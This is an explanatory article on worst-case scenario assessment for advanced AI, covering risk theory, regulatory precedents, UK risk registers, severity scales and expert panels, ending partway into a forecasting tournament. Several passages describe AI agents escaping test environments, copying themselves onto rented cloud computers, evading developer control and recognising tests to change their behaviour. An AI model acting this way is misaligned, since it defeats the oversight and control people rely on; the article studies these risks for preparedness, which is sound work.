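# Worst-case scenario assessment for advanced AI

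## What a worst-case assessment is and when it is needed

A worst-case assessment of advanced AI is a structured study of how the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe, or help people to cause one, and of what governments and companies should do about it beforehand. It is built from worst-case scenarios, each of which describes a course of events leading to the most severe harm within bounds the assessors have stated. The term comes from safety engineering, where Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* defines a worst-case accident scenario as the one with the highest consequence that is physically possible. Physical limits are useful in assessing a chemical plant, because a tank holds only so much gas, but they hardly restrict the harm a general-purpose technology could cause. Assessors of AI therefore have to specify a country, a period and a kind of harm before they can identify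 the worst case.

In a hypothetical case, a cyberattack shuts down a country's electricity and payment systems for a week. The attack could come from AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that escape a company's test environment, or from criminals using a model that anyone can download. Analysts can describe either course of events in some detail and estimate roughly how a week without power and card payments would affect hospitals, shops and wages. They are much less likely to agree on the probability of such an attack.

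### Risk as three questions

The most widely used definition of risk in this field comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a paper that takes several of its examples from nuclear power. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each row of the resulting table holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of rows:

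*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shortcut "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. In a hypothetical example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €10 billion has the same product as a certain loss of €10 million. A finance ministry can budget for the certain loss but has no budget line for the €10 billion one.

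In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick define the set of scenarios and damages without their probabilities, {(*s*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, as a hazard, meaning a source of danger. They give the example of the ocean, which is the same hazard to a rowboat and to the liner Queen Elizabeth, although the liner's passengers run far less risk because the ship is a better safeguard. American insurers already do part of their work without probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) reports that the law requires them to project their losses from kinds of terrorist attack that have never occurred. One request from 2024 described a car bomb scattering radioactive material over Atlanta and specified the street corner and wind direction. In the passage quoted in the paper, insurers are asked for the size of the losses but not their probability.

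Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the week-long outage would cost €20 billion. One expert puts its chance over the next five years at one in 20, another at one in 5,000. The expected loss is then either €1 billion or €4 million, and the outage ranks at the top of a list of national risks or near the bottom, depending on which expert the minister believes. The sequence of events, the damage, and the list of people who would have to act in the first hour are the same under both estimates, and a worst-case assessment starts from these.

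### Known odds, missing odds and missing outcomes

A probability can be missing for more than one reason. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for situations in which people know every possible outcome and the odds of each. A firm in that position can pool many ventures and treat its losses as a fixed cost, which makes insurance possible. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can measure the odds, usually because the situation is so unusual that there are no similar cases to count. Later writers call this Knightian uncertainty. The invented outage is an example because an analyst can list it and its variants but does not have a hundred comparable weeks from which to compute a rate.

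The outcome may also be one that nobody has thought of. Knight briefly mentioned occurrences so "revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. Carpenter and colleagues treat such outcomes as the central difficulty with frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has yet imagined, and they point out that analysts cannot assign a probability to an event they cannot describe. Writing scenarios helps because it identifies events that nobody had imagined and so could not prepare for.

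Kaplan and Garrick faced a version of this problem in the dispute over an American study of reactor safety. Critics distrusted any finite list of accidents because it might leave out the dangerous one. Kaplan and Garrick replied in part by adding a row called "other" to the table and asking what probability to assign it. This makes the list logically complete but gives a planner nothing to prepare for. Their more useful reply was that whatever a country does instead of building reactors has unlisted dangers too, so an incomplete list is not by itself a reason to reject reactors. The same reasoning applies to a ministry considering whether to keep AI out of its electricity grid.

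Planners also need a term that covers disagreement as well as ignorance. The standard one is deep uncertainty, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) defined in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. It exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the conceptual models that describe how the main driving forces act on one another;
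- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

This is broader than Knight's idea, which concerns only the odds. In the outage case, engineers might disagree about how the system works, such as how long payments would continue after the power fails. Even if everyone accepted the same odds, a bank regulator and an AI company could still disagree about whether avoiding the outage justifies holding back a useful model for a year.

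Lempert and colleagues therefore warned that a policy tuned to one best guess may fail if events turn out differently. British pandemic planning is an example. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans fitted a different kind of pandemic from COVID-19 and did not account for people spreading a virus without symptoms. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

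### Forecasts, capability tests and safety cases

Three other kinds of work on AI risk are easy to confuse with a worst-case assessment. One is forecasting, which puts a date or a probability on an event and so helps a decision-maker judge how urgent it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, finds that some inputs to AI forecasts, such as trends in computing power and investment, have real predictive value. But a decision-maker who knows that an event has a 20 per cent chance still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. The study compares this situation with defence planning, where officials prepare for a contingency while they still disagree about its probability.

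A capability test measures what a model can do, usually on a fixed set of tasks known as a benchmark. A government needs to know whether a downloadable model can find exploitable faults in the software that banks run, and writing scenarios cannot establish that. But Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks themselves. A test score is only one input to a risk analysis, because it omits who would attack, which target they would choose and how they would get from the model to the harm. A reassuring score needs particular care, because the International AI Safety Report of 2026, an expert review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, found that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit (reported in a release from AAP, *2026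 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The developer bears the burden of proof. The British nuclear industry has had a formal version since 1965. A good safety case gives a regulator reasons that can be inspected and challenged. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that most current AI safety cases fall short of the original practice. Developers tend to argue, once a model is finished, that testers found nothing dangerous in it. Aircraft makers, by contrast, rely on engineering decisions they made throughout development, and test flights are only one part of their argument. Without such decisions to draw on, a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", an exercise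 in approving a decision already made.

Someone building a safety case looks for the smallest body of evidence that makes the claim of safety credible, while a scenario builder looks for ways things could go wrong. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat the two as complementary, with scenarios serving as evidence inside the safety case's argument. A safety case also covers only one system in one setting, but the criminals in the invented outage might combine several models, and none of the developers presented their models as safe for running an attack on a power grid.

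A worst-case assessment traces the route from the source of danger to the harm and identifies the points where somebody could interrupt it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Imagining this happening today raises the questions of who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency has the legal power to make a cloud company shut the machines down. A government can answer these questions without knowing how likely the scenario is. The assessment cannot show that any current model can copy itself in this way, which requires testing, and it does not predict when this could happen.

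A worst-case assessment also cannot determine how much money to spend on the danger. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. They reproduce a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell that runs from level 0, naming the hazard, to level 5, a family of probability curves that also shows how confident the analysts are. Finding the worst case is level 1. It is disputed whether an assessment of AI can get much higher while experts disagree so widely.

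### Why AI strains the ranking of risks

The United Kingdom's National Risk Register plots impact against likelihood, so that a minister can compare a pandemic with a cyberattack on a single chart. This works fairly well for harms that recur. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of liver damage caused by medicines. Doctors know what it looks like and how serious it is, but not how often a new drug will cause it. Medicine took more than a century to get to this point, by developing shared vocabularies, diagnostic tools and systems for reporting side effects.

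Little data of this kind exists for AI. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments are too few to estimate a rate from. Estimating uplift, the added ability to do harm that an AI system gives a person or group, also requires knowing how often the same people would succeed without the system. Touzet and colleagues note that data on this baseline is scarce too.

The technology also changes faster than a register does. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. By the time a minister reads an analyst's estimate of likelihood, developers may have replaced the generation of models it describes. Users also find applications that no developer foresaw, so analysts have no complete list of uses to assess.

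The harm also depends on the people at both ends of the attack. The same model might cause an afternoon of disruption in a country whose banks have practised working offline, but a week of it in a country whose banks have not. Attackers learn as well. Touzet and colleagues use the example of phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages to obtain passwords. A criminal learns from the first hundred failures, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

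Further study has not brought experts into agreement. According to Sarma and colleagues, in early 2026 the central estimates for artificial general intelligence from prediction markets and models based on computing power fell in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047. Part of this gap arises because the survey's answers date from 2023 and it asked about machines that outperform people at every task, a stricter standard than "most economically valuable work". Better definitions will not remove all of the disagreement, because the RAND researchers also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timing and danger.

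A ranking handles such cases badly and sometimes omits them. The National Security Risk Assessment, the basis for the British register, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues, who argue for a different method, point out that these rules exclude the kind of novel risk that advanced AI poses, although some forecasts now put its likelihood well above that threshold. A ranking can therefore omit a danger because nobody could estimate it, which is not evidence that the danger is remote.

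### The case against dwelling on the worst

An official who spends a year on the week-long blackout cannot spend that year on more common dangers. People tend to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, and Touzet and colleagues warn that experts may overrate a much-discussed theoretical danger relative to more mundane and common ones. The more common dangers are already present. *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the 2026 safety report, cites growing evidence of real harm from AI and lists misleading information, labour market disruption and cyberattacks among the dangers.

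Of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used, 12 concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues say that this skewed the resulting list of capabilities the country needed, at the expense of other threats.

Defenders of scenario work reply that it can also calm people down. Carpenter and colleagues argue that implausible alarming stories become less convincing when one person has to spell out every step and another has to quantify the story. They support this with a mathematical model, not a record of assessments that worked. Touzet and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, that modellers who are short of time may underestimate catastrophic outcomes.

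The problem in the American example seems to lie mainly in how officials chose the scenarios, and a better selection rule would have reduced it. But a better rule would not add staff or money, so the complaint that worst-case work crowds out likelier harms still stands. This is a reason to reserve worst-case assessment for the decisions that need it. Where harms recur and analysts can count them, ordinary ranking and insurance work better and more cheaply. The case for worst-case assessment is strongest when a harm would be very hard to reverse and informed people dispute its odds, especially if preparing would take longer than any warning is likely to allow.

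### The order of the work

1. Those who commission the assessment state the decision they face and fix the bounds within which "worst" has a meaning.
2. They choose experts who know different parts of the problem, and collect their judgements in a way that keeps the disagreements visible.
3. The group writes scenarios under a rule that spreads them across the possibilities, so that they do not all cluster around the danger in the news.
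4. Analysts trace the causal pathway in each scenario, the linked steps from the source of danger to the harm, and check every step against evidence.
5. They estimate likelihoods where they have grounds to, and elsewhere they say openly that they cannot.
6. Officials and company staff play the scenarios through in exercises, which show them who lacks the authority, the information or the equipment to act.
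7. Decision-makers look for measures that do acceptably well whichever expert turns out to be right.
8. They write the results into plans with named owners, and agree in advance which events will trigger a revision.

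## Setting the question and deciding how bad "worst" is

Whoever commissions a worst-case assessment has to decide the following before the analysts start: whose decision it will serve, how far ahead it will look, how it will measure harm, how much harm is enough to count, and which assumptions the analysts will set at their worst values. Changing any of these choices can change the worst case.

In the hypothetical week-long outage, an AI company deciding whether to run a risky test can tighten the test environment or cancel the test, but it cannot stock diesel for hospital generators. The company's analysts can reasonably end their analysis soon after the agents leave its network. A minister's analysts need to cover everything that happens after that, but they can treat the escape more briefly, since criminals with a downloaded model could cause the same blackout without anything escaping.

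The choice of time horizon can by itself move a danger up or down a ranking. Suppose an attack has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 4 per cent over two years and almost 10 per cent over five. The horizon also determines which measures are worth considering. If an emergency law takes three years to pass, an assessment covering only two years will show no benefit from it.

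The worst week for an outage can depend on how analysts measure harm. If they count money, the worst time for card payments to fail is probably just before Christmas. If they count deaths, the worst time is more likely to be a cold spell in January, when people who rely on electric heating or a ventilator at home are in most danger. Whether the study includes the outage then depends on the threshold for harm. A threshold of €100 million would include an afternoon of serious disruption at one large bank, while a threshold of €100 billion would exclude the whole outage, which has a hypothetical cost of €20 billion.

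Several mildly cautious assumptions can also combine into a case that almost never happens. Five independent conditions, each bad enough to occur only one time in ten, occur together one time in 100,000. The combination is much more likely if the conditions share a cause, such as one attacker who cuts the power and also disables the backup communications. Analysts should therefore list the assumptions they have set at their worst and give a reason for each.

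### Three bounds

People use "worst case" for at least three different limits. The examples in the table are invented.

| Bound | What it admits | What it leaves out | The outage under this bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst conceivable | Anything that nobody can show to be impossible | Only the impossible | Power stays off for a year in several countries |
| Worst credible | Harm that follows from steps with evidence behind them, however unlikely the whole chain | Steps that rest on conjecture | A week without power or card payments, in a cold January |
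| Reasonable worst case | The worst version that planners judge plausible enough to prepare for | Conjecture and the extreme tail | Two days without power in one region, and four days without card payments |

To set a worst credible case, planners have to judge the evidence. For a reasonable worst case they also have to judge likelihood, because they cannot cut off the extreme tail until they roughly agree where it begins. That is difficult for AI, where the two experts who put the outage at one in 20 and one in 5,000 might well disagree about whether it belongs in a reasonable worst case or in the tail. Under deep uncertainty, the worst credible case is usually the better starting bound, although planners may still need the reasonable worst case when they divide a budget.

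### What regulators have tried

American environmental law at first defined the worst case very broadly. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued a rule for federal agencies planning projects whose effects were unknown. If the missing information was too expensive to obtain, or science could not supply it, the agency had to write a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable that case was. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court held that the rule required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse a supertanker losing its entire cargo in Galveston Bay, Texas, where an oil port was planned.

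The rule set no limit on how bad a scenario had to be considered, so an opponent of a project could always propose something worse than the agency had studied and ask a court to order another analysis. The council withdrew the requirement in 1986, complaining that it led to endless speculation. The new text in effect replaced the worst conceivable case with the worst credible one. It still covered low-probability catastrophes, but only if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and the analysis did not rest on pure conjecture.

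The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute about a ski resort in Washington State and the mule deer that wintered nearby. State officials feared that the herd could shrink by half, while the Forest Service expected a much smaller loss. An appeals court had demanded a worst-case analysis, but the Supreme Court ruled that the statute had never required one. The council repealed its environmental review regulations in 2025, but the 1986 wording is still a good test of whether a scenario belongs in an assessment.

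The US Environmental Protection Agency dealt with speculation differently, by prescribing the assumptions behind the worst case. Under its 1996 chemical-safety rule, a plant that stores more than a set amount of a toxic gas has to assume that its largest vessel or pipe releases everything in ten minutes. The plant also has to assume light wind and stable air, which keep the cloud together, unless local weather records justify assuming conditions that disperse gas faster. It may count on a wall or enclosure that works without power or people, but not on sprinklers or an emergency crew. It then calculates how far away the gas would still be dangerous. The plant also has to analyze a more likely "alternative" release, for which it may count on the sprinklers.

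A recipe makes two plants comparable and settles most arguments about what to assume, but it can leave out scenarios such as a saboteur opening several tanks at once. Nobody can write an equally exact recipe for AI because it has no equivalent of the largest tank. The distinction between kinds of protection still carries over well. Payment cards that work without a network are like the wall, while a national cyber response team is like the sprinklers. A cautious assessor of the outage would first consider what happens if the team arrives late.

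Nuclear regulators use the design-basis accident, which a plant's designers must show the plant can survive without endangering the public. A classic example is the sudden break of a reactor's largest coolant pipe, and the designers must also assume that a piece of safety equipment fails at the same time. This gives engineers and inspectors a definite standard to work to. The drawback is that plants may not prepare for anything worse. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi had prepared for a tsunami of a little under 6 metres, but the one that struck in 2011 reached about 14. American regulators afterwards ordered American plants to have equipment, such as portable pumps and generators, ready for accidents beyond the design basis.

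### How the British assessment sets its limits

The UK government uses the reasonable worst case. An undated official method paper, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, sets out the classified National Security Risk Assessment's two-year limit and its minimum likelihood of one in 100,000. A risk could qualify without meeting that minimum if there was credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to attack and that the country was vulnerable.

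The exception matters for AI because it allows a malicious threat to be included without a probability estimate. Criminals with a downloaded model could qualify if intelligence officers had evidence about their plans and skills. AI agents that left a test environment without anyone intending it would presumably have had to meet the minimum probability.

The published rules have since changed. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials now assess malicious risks over two years, because such threats change quickly, and all other risks over five. The lowest of the five likelihood bands covers anything under 0.2 per cent. The guide mentions no floor in its account of the method, though the classified assessment may still have one. Mengesha and colleagues' criticism of the two-year limit and the floor therefore fits the older paper better than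 the current guide.

The split horizon can put the same outage in different probability bands depending on its cause. The two-year window applies if criminals start it, and the five-year window presumably applies if straying agents start it by accident. With the steady 2 per cent annual chance used above in both cases, the outage falls in the 1 to 5 per cent band if criminals start it and the 5 to 25 per cent band if agents do.

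AI appears in this system mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Acute risks are sudden events such as a flood or a terrorist attack. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, including AI. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered a written parliamentary question about putting loss-of-control scenarios in the next National Risk Register (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In these scenarios, AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. Jarvis did not promise to include them, and pointed to a separate AI risk register at the science and technology department that already does.

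One reasonable defence of this arrangement is that the UK Government prepares for the consequences that many risks share, whatever the cause. A hospital, for example, needs the same generator whoever cut the power. The 2026 register includes a national power outage, rated low in likelihood and catastrophic in impact. The Record reported that an earlier edition also described a cyberattack that brings down the whole electricity transmission system. Officials responsible for each acute risk now have to show how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse.

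The defence is weaker for the people who have to stop the attack. Mengesha and colleagues object to the chronic label as well as to the floor, because the label leaves no place for a sudden AI crisis. If agents are still running on rented computers when engineers restart the grid, the agents may bring it down again, which a plan for an ordinary power cut would not need to cover.

### One influenza scenario

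The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* examines what happened when the UK used a single reasonable worst case to represent a whole group of dangers. A briefing note for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year, based on three in the twentieth century. The reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths.

The assessments had only one other scenario for human infectious disease, and it was much smaller. In the 2019 edition, the pandemic influenza scenario had 820,000 deaths, and the scenario for a new disease other than influenza had 200. Officials had based the second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 alone. The expert committee that advised them had called such an event likely but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. Neither scenario covered a new virus that spread as widely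 as influenza, and nobody had to prepare for one separately.

Officials had meant influenza to represent other pandemics. The older method paper told departments to offer one generic scenario instead of several with very similar consequences, which keeps a register short. But two diseases can kill similar numbers and still call for different responses. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that planners concentrated on coping with influenza's effects and gave too little thought to stopping a disease from spreading, so they took the level of deaths as given. As a result, the skills and equipment for mass testing, tracing and isolation received too little attention.

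The inquiry also found that planners had underestimated how one failure sets off the next, including failures that the response causes, and had given too little thought to people whom poverty or poor health made vulnerable. It found only a weak connection between the assessment and the actual plans. Successive assessments said that the health department had a contingency plan for SARS, but when the inquiry asked for a UK-wide plan, it received none and was not satisfied that one had ever existed.

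A reasonable worst case can also mislead people once a crisis has begun. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* reports evidence from Lord Sedwill, a former head of the civil service. He said ministers acted slowly in early 2020 because the government dwelt on how likely the reasonable worst case was and thought too little about what was likely to happen. Dame Deirdre Hine had warned in 2010, after the swine flu pandemic, that people might mistake such scenarios for predictions.

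The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended moving away from relying on single reasonable worst cases and towards using a wider range of scenarios. The government agreed that planning should not rest on one scenario alone and promised to give variations more prominence. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that pandemic planning now includes all five routes by which a disease can spread. It still describes one reasonable worst case for each risk, so the reform has widened the pandemic scenario, which was the most criticised, more visibly than it has changed the method.

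### The climate dispute

The influenza planners left out a danger that experts could have described. Climate researchers have argued about whether their own field also neglects extremes or gives them too much weight. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) argued that the field neglects them. It called for far more research on warming of 3°C or more by 2100 and on how it might lead to mass deaths through war, hunger or financial collapse as well as heat. It added that extreme warming could occur even if emissions fall, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond.

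Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that researchers already relied heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions, so the extremes were hardly neglected. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic climate risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study.

Much of the argument concerns RCP8.5, a pathway of greenhouse gas concentrations that adds about 8.5 watts of heating per square metre by 2100. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, but many later studies called it "business as usual" and presented its results as what would happen without new climate policy. *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Hausfather and Peters, 2020) objected that the pathway implied roughly a fivefold rise in coal use by 2100. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy,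 2020) defended the pathway for studies that run to mid-century, finding that it matched total emissions since 2005 to within about 1 per cent.

In *What's The Worst Case?*, Curry (2024) distinguishes improbable scenarios, which have a chance below 10 per cent, from implausible ones. She criticises RCP8.5 as implausible, but thinks the real worst case could still be severe, because simulations driven by emissions leave some possible futures unexplored and a few of those may occur. She counts a large rise in sea level from the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet among the potential surprises.

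Both complaints could be right. A field can run an excessive emissions pathway through many models and still publish little about war or famine. The problem with RCP8.5 was largely its labelling, as later users lost sight of its original purpose. The same could easily happen to the outage. A newspaper that reported €20 billion as the expected cost of AI attacks would be turning a planning case into a forecast. Every figure from a worst-case assessment should appear with its bound, in the chart or sentence that other people are likely to copy.

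### Severity scales for AI

California's SB 53, a 2025 law that obliges large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, draws a single line. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The incident must also involve one of these:

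- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition treats the two versions of the outage differently. Agents that leave a test environment have evaded their developer's control. Criminals who direct a model closely are, in a sense, overseeing it, so their attack might fall outside the definition even if it caused the same blackout. It is also unclear whether a week of lost sales counts as loss of property. If it does not, most of the €20 billion would not count, and the outage may have to qualify through its deaths and injuries. SB 53 is a sensible starting point for a threshold, but a government that adopted the whole definition could exclude the criminal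 attack.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper discusses a Harvard pre-mortem, an exercise in which participants assume a failure has already happened and ask what caused it. His group defined a major AI-enabled terrorist incident as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damages. They chose these thresholds because certain AI laws use similar ones.

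These numbers are low by the standards of national planning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes cyberattacks that the 2026 register rates "moderate", a rating that covers up to 200 deaths. An incident could therefore exceed California's threshold for catastrophic harm and still score three out of five on the UK register. The two thresholds serve different purposes, and a duty on companies to look for a danger can reasonably begin at a lower level of harm than a national emergency plan.

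Mengesha and colleagues use a coarser scale of three levels: systemic or national, global catastrophic, and existential. The outage, confined to one country, is at the first level. The choice of level affects which capabilities a government would acquire. In a pilot study that rated only 13 of 65 possible government capabilities, they found that containment was the only one that existential scenarios required and global catastrophic ones did not. Containment here means the ability to contain models, their deployment, and the computers and infrastructure they run on. They treat the numbers as illustrative. Even so, the result suggests that a minister who studied only the most extreme level would end up with a short and unusual list of capabilities.

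Neither scale deals with how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to add this in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough to price. They then proposed three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and its cost stays below a national threshold of about $1.4 billion. The figure is a US government threshold of $1 billion from 2011, adjusted for inflation.
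- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as harm can be, as in human extinction.

To place scenarios of such different sizes on one chart, they converted cost into a score on a logarithmic scale, where *d* is the cost in dollars:

score = 100 × log₁₀(*d*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

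Extinction, priced at $550 trillion, scores 100, and the national threshold scores 62. The hypothetical €20 billion outage scores about 70, treating euros as dollars. The eight-point gap between the outage and the national threshold represents a fourteenfold difference in cost, which a reader could easily miss. The outage would count as bounded loss of control if AI agents caused it, but not as loss of control if criminals caused it while still in control of their model.

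The chart has a second axis for persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt. The published scenarios included too little information about this, so Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes, and for now the second adds no information. The least costly of the 12 scenarios had an estimated cost of about $30 billion, and four ended in extinction. The set therefore offers little to an analyst who wants a worked example on the scale of the outage.

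### The outage, specified

With these precedents, analysts can turn the outage into a question they can work on. The country and all the numbers are invented.

- **Decision.** The minister for national resilience, in a country of 20 million people, must decide what to fund in the next budget and which emergency powers to request from parliament.
- **Horizon.** The assessment covers attacks that begin within five years, which leaves time to pass a law and install equipment. Criminals and straying agents get the same horizon.
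- **Measure of harm.** Analysts count deaths above the normal number for the season and the total economic loss, including lost trade. They record separately how long it takes to stop the attackers or the agents.
- **Threshold.** A scenario qualifies at 100 deaths or €5 billion.
- **Bound.** The assessment looks for the worst credible case, so every step needs support from a past incident, a test or an engineering analysis.
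- **Assumptions at their worst.** The attack comes in a cold week in January. Nobody notices the intrusion until the power fails, and any criminals have the strongest downloadable model of the day.
- **Assumptions at ordinary values.** Heavy grid equipment survives, fuel deliveries continue after the first day, and neighbouring countries help.

The finance ministry might well object that it is too pessimistic to assume the intrusion goes undetected, and the grid operator might object that it is too optimistic to assume the equipment survives. Each can see which assumption to challenge, and the analysts can change it and run the case again. The minister also orders one scenario beyond the bound, in which the attack wrecks heavy equipment and the power stays off for a month, to find out which preparations would stop working.

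## Choosing the experts and organising their disagreement

Nobody can judge the whole week-long outage alone. Judging whether a downloadable model can help criminals through a long intrusion requires expertise in AI, while estimating how long the power stays off afterwards requires knowing how engineers restart a grid, and few people know much about both. Whoever runs the assessment has to find someone for each step and then get these people to share what they know with one another, which is often harder than finding them.

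### Who can judge each step

The outage scenario starts with a claim about what an AI system can do. In the criminal version, the downloaded model has to keep working through a long intrusion while people of modest skill correct it. In the accidental version, the agents have to leave the test environment and keep running somewhere else. AI researchers know how often a system that passes a test fails on a longer or messier task, and how easily users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. A panel without AI researchers will probably argue from the latest demonstration in the news, or from its members' experience of much older models.

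Security experts judge whether a capable model would lead to a successful attack. The panel needs penetration testers, who know which targets are worth attacking, and network defenders, who know what would set off an alarm. A panel with neither might assume that an intruder who can read an electricity company's email can also switch off its substations. Companies commonly keep their email and substation control networks separate, so the panel needs evidence that an intruder could cross from one to the other. Such a panel might also assume that the networks are separate because the company's diagrams show them that way, when in practice they are connected.

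After the power fails, the harm depends largely on how people and institutions behave. Sociologists who study disasters have generally found mass panic to be rare, but an engineer writing the scenario may assume that the public will panic. A rush for cash is more plausible, because it is sensible for each household to withdraw some, even though this empties the machines sooner for everybody. An economist would also ask what a bank gains by reporting an intrusion early, when its rivals stay quiet and its customers might leave. If it gains little, the police will hear about the attack late, which changes the scenario well before the blackout.

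The people who run grids and banks are best placed to judge how recovery would go. Most large power stations need electricity to start, so after a complete blackout engineers begin with the few that can start without it and reconnect the country piece by piece, keeping supply and demand in balance. Banks have to work out which payments went through before the failure. Suppose AI researchers and security experts alone write a scenario in which the defenders shut the attackers out on the second evening. They might well record a two-day outage. A grid operator could add five days for a cautious restart, because engineers would want to check every control system before relying on it again. The minister would then see that spending money on a faster restart might shorten the outage more than spending it on catching the intruders sooner.

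### Forty people in Arizona

In an early attempt to bring several of these groups together, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the physicist Lawrence Krauss and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn organised "Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes" at Arizona State University on 24–26 February 2017. According to a 2017 Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished, Tallinn and Elon Musk provided funding, and some 40 scientists, cybersecurity experts and policy specialists took part.

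As homework, participants had to submit a worst-case scenario set five to 25 years ahead and based on technology that existed or looked possible. The winning entrants led the sessions. In each session, a red team of about four experts attacked and a blue team of about four others defended. The scenarios ranged from stock-market manipulation to global warfare.

The session closest to the outage concerned a cyber weapon that hides, resists removal and spreads beyond its target. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, led it with John Launchbury of the American defence research agency DARPA. The blue team argued that an attack using advanced AI would need so much computing power and communication that defenders would notice it. The red team replied that attackers could hide the activity behind something innocent, such as an addictive video game. Launchbury thought the blue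 team had not done well. In the stock-market session, the blue team suggested using a database of known attacks to recognise manipulators, much as antivirus software recognises malware, though this would presumably work less well against new types of attack.

The organisers planned to publish materials from the closed sessions and considered holding further workshops on one or two of the scenarios. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge sent two people and afterwards listed some lessons. It wanted more work on the overlap between AI safety and cybersecurity, and saw room for new regulation in automated finance and healthcare. These were reasonable subjects to pursue, but neither account mentions a deadline or a person responsible for any of them.

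Bloomberg's description of the participants mentions no one who runs a bank or a power grid, and the cyber debate it describes covered detection but not recovery. Another weakness of the format was that the people who had thought of the scenarios also led the discussion of them. A weekend debate could identify the question of whether defenders could spot the computing traffic, but this was partly a question of fact, and answering it would have taken measurements.

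### Specialists and superforecasters

Organisers of mixed groups often hope that discussion will bring members closer to agreement. The largest test of this on catastrophic risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran from June to October 2022. It had 89 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. Participants worked through four stages, and the institute paid bonuses for arguments that other participants found persuasive.

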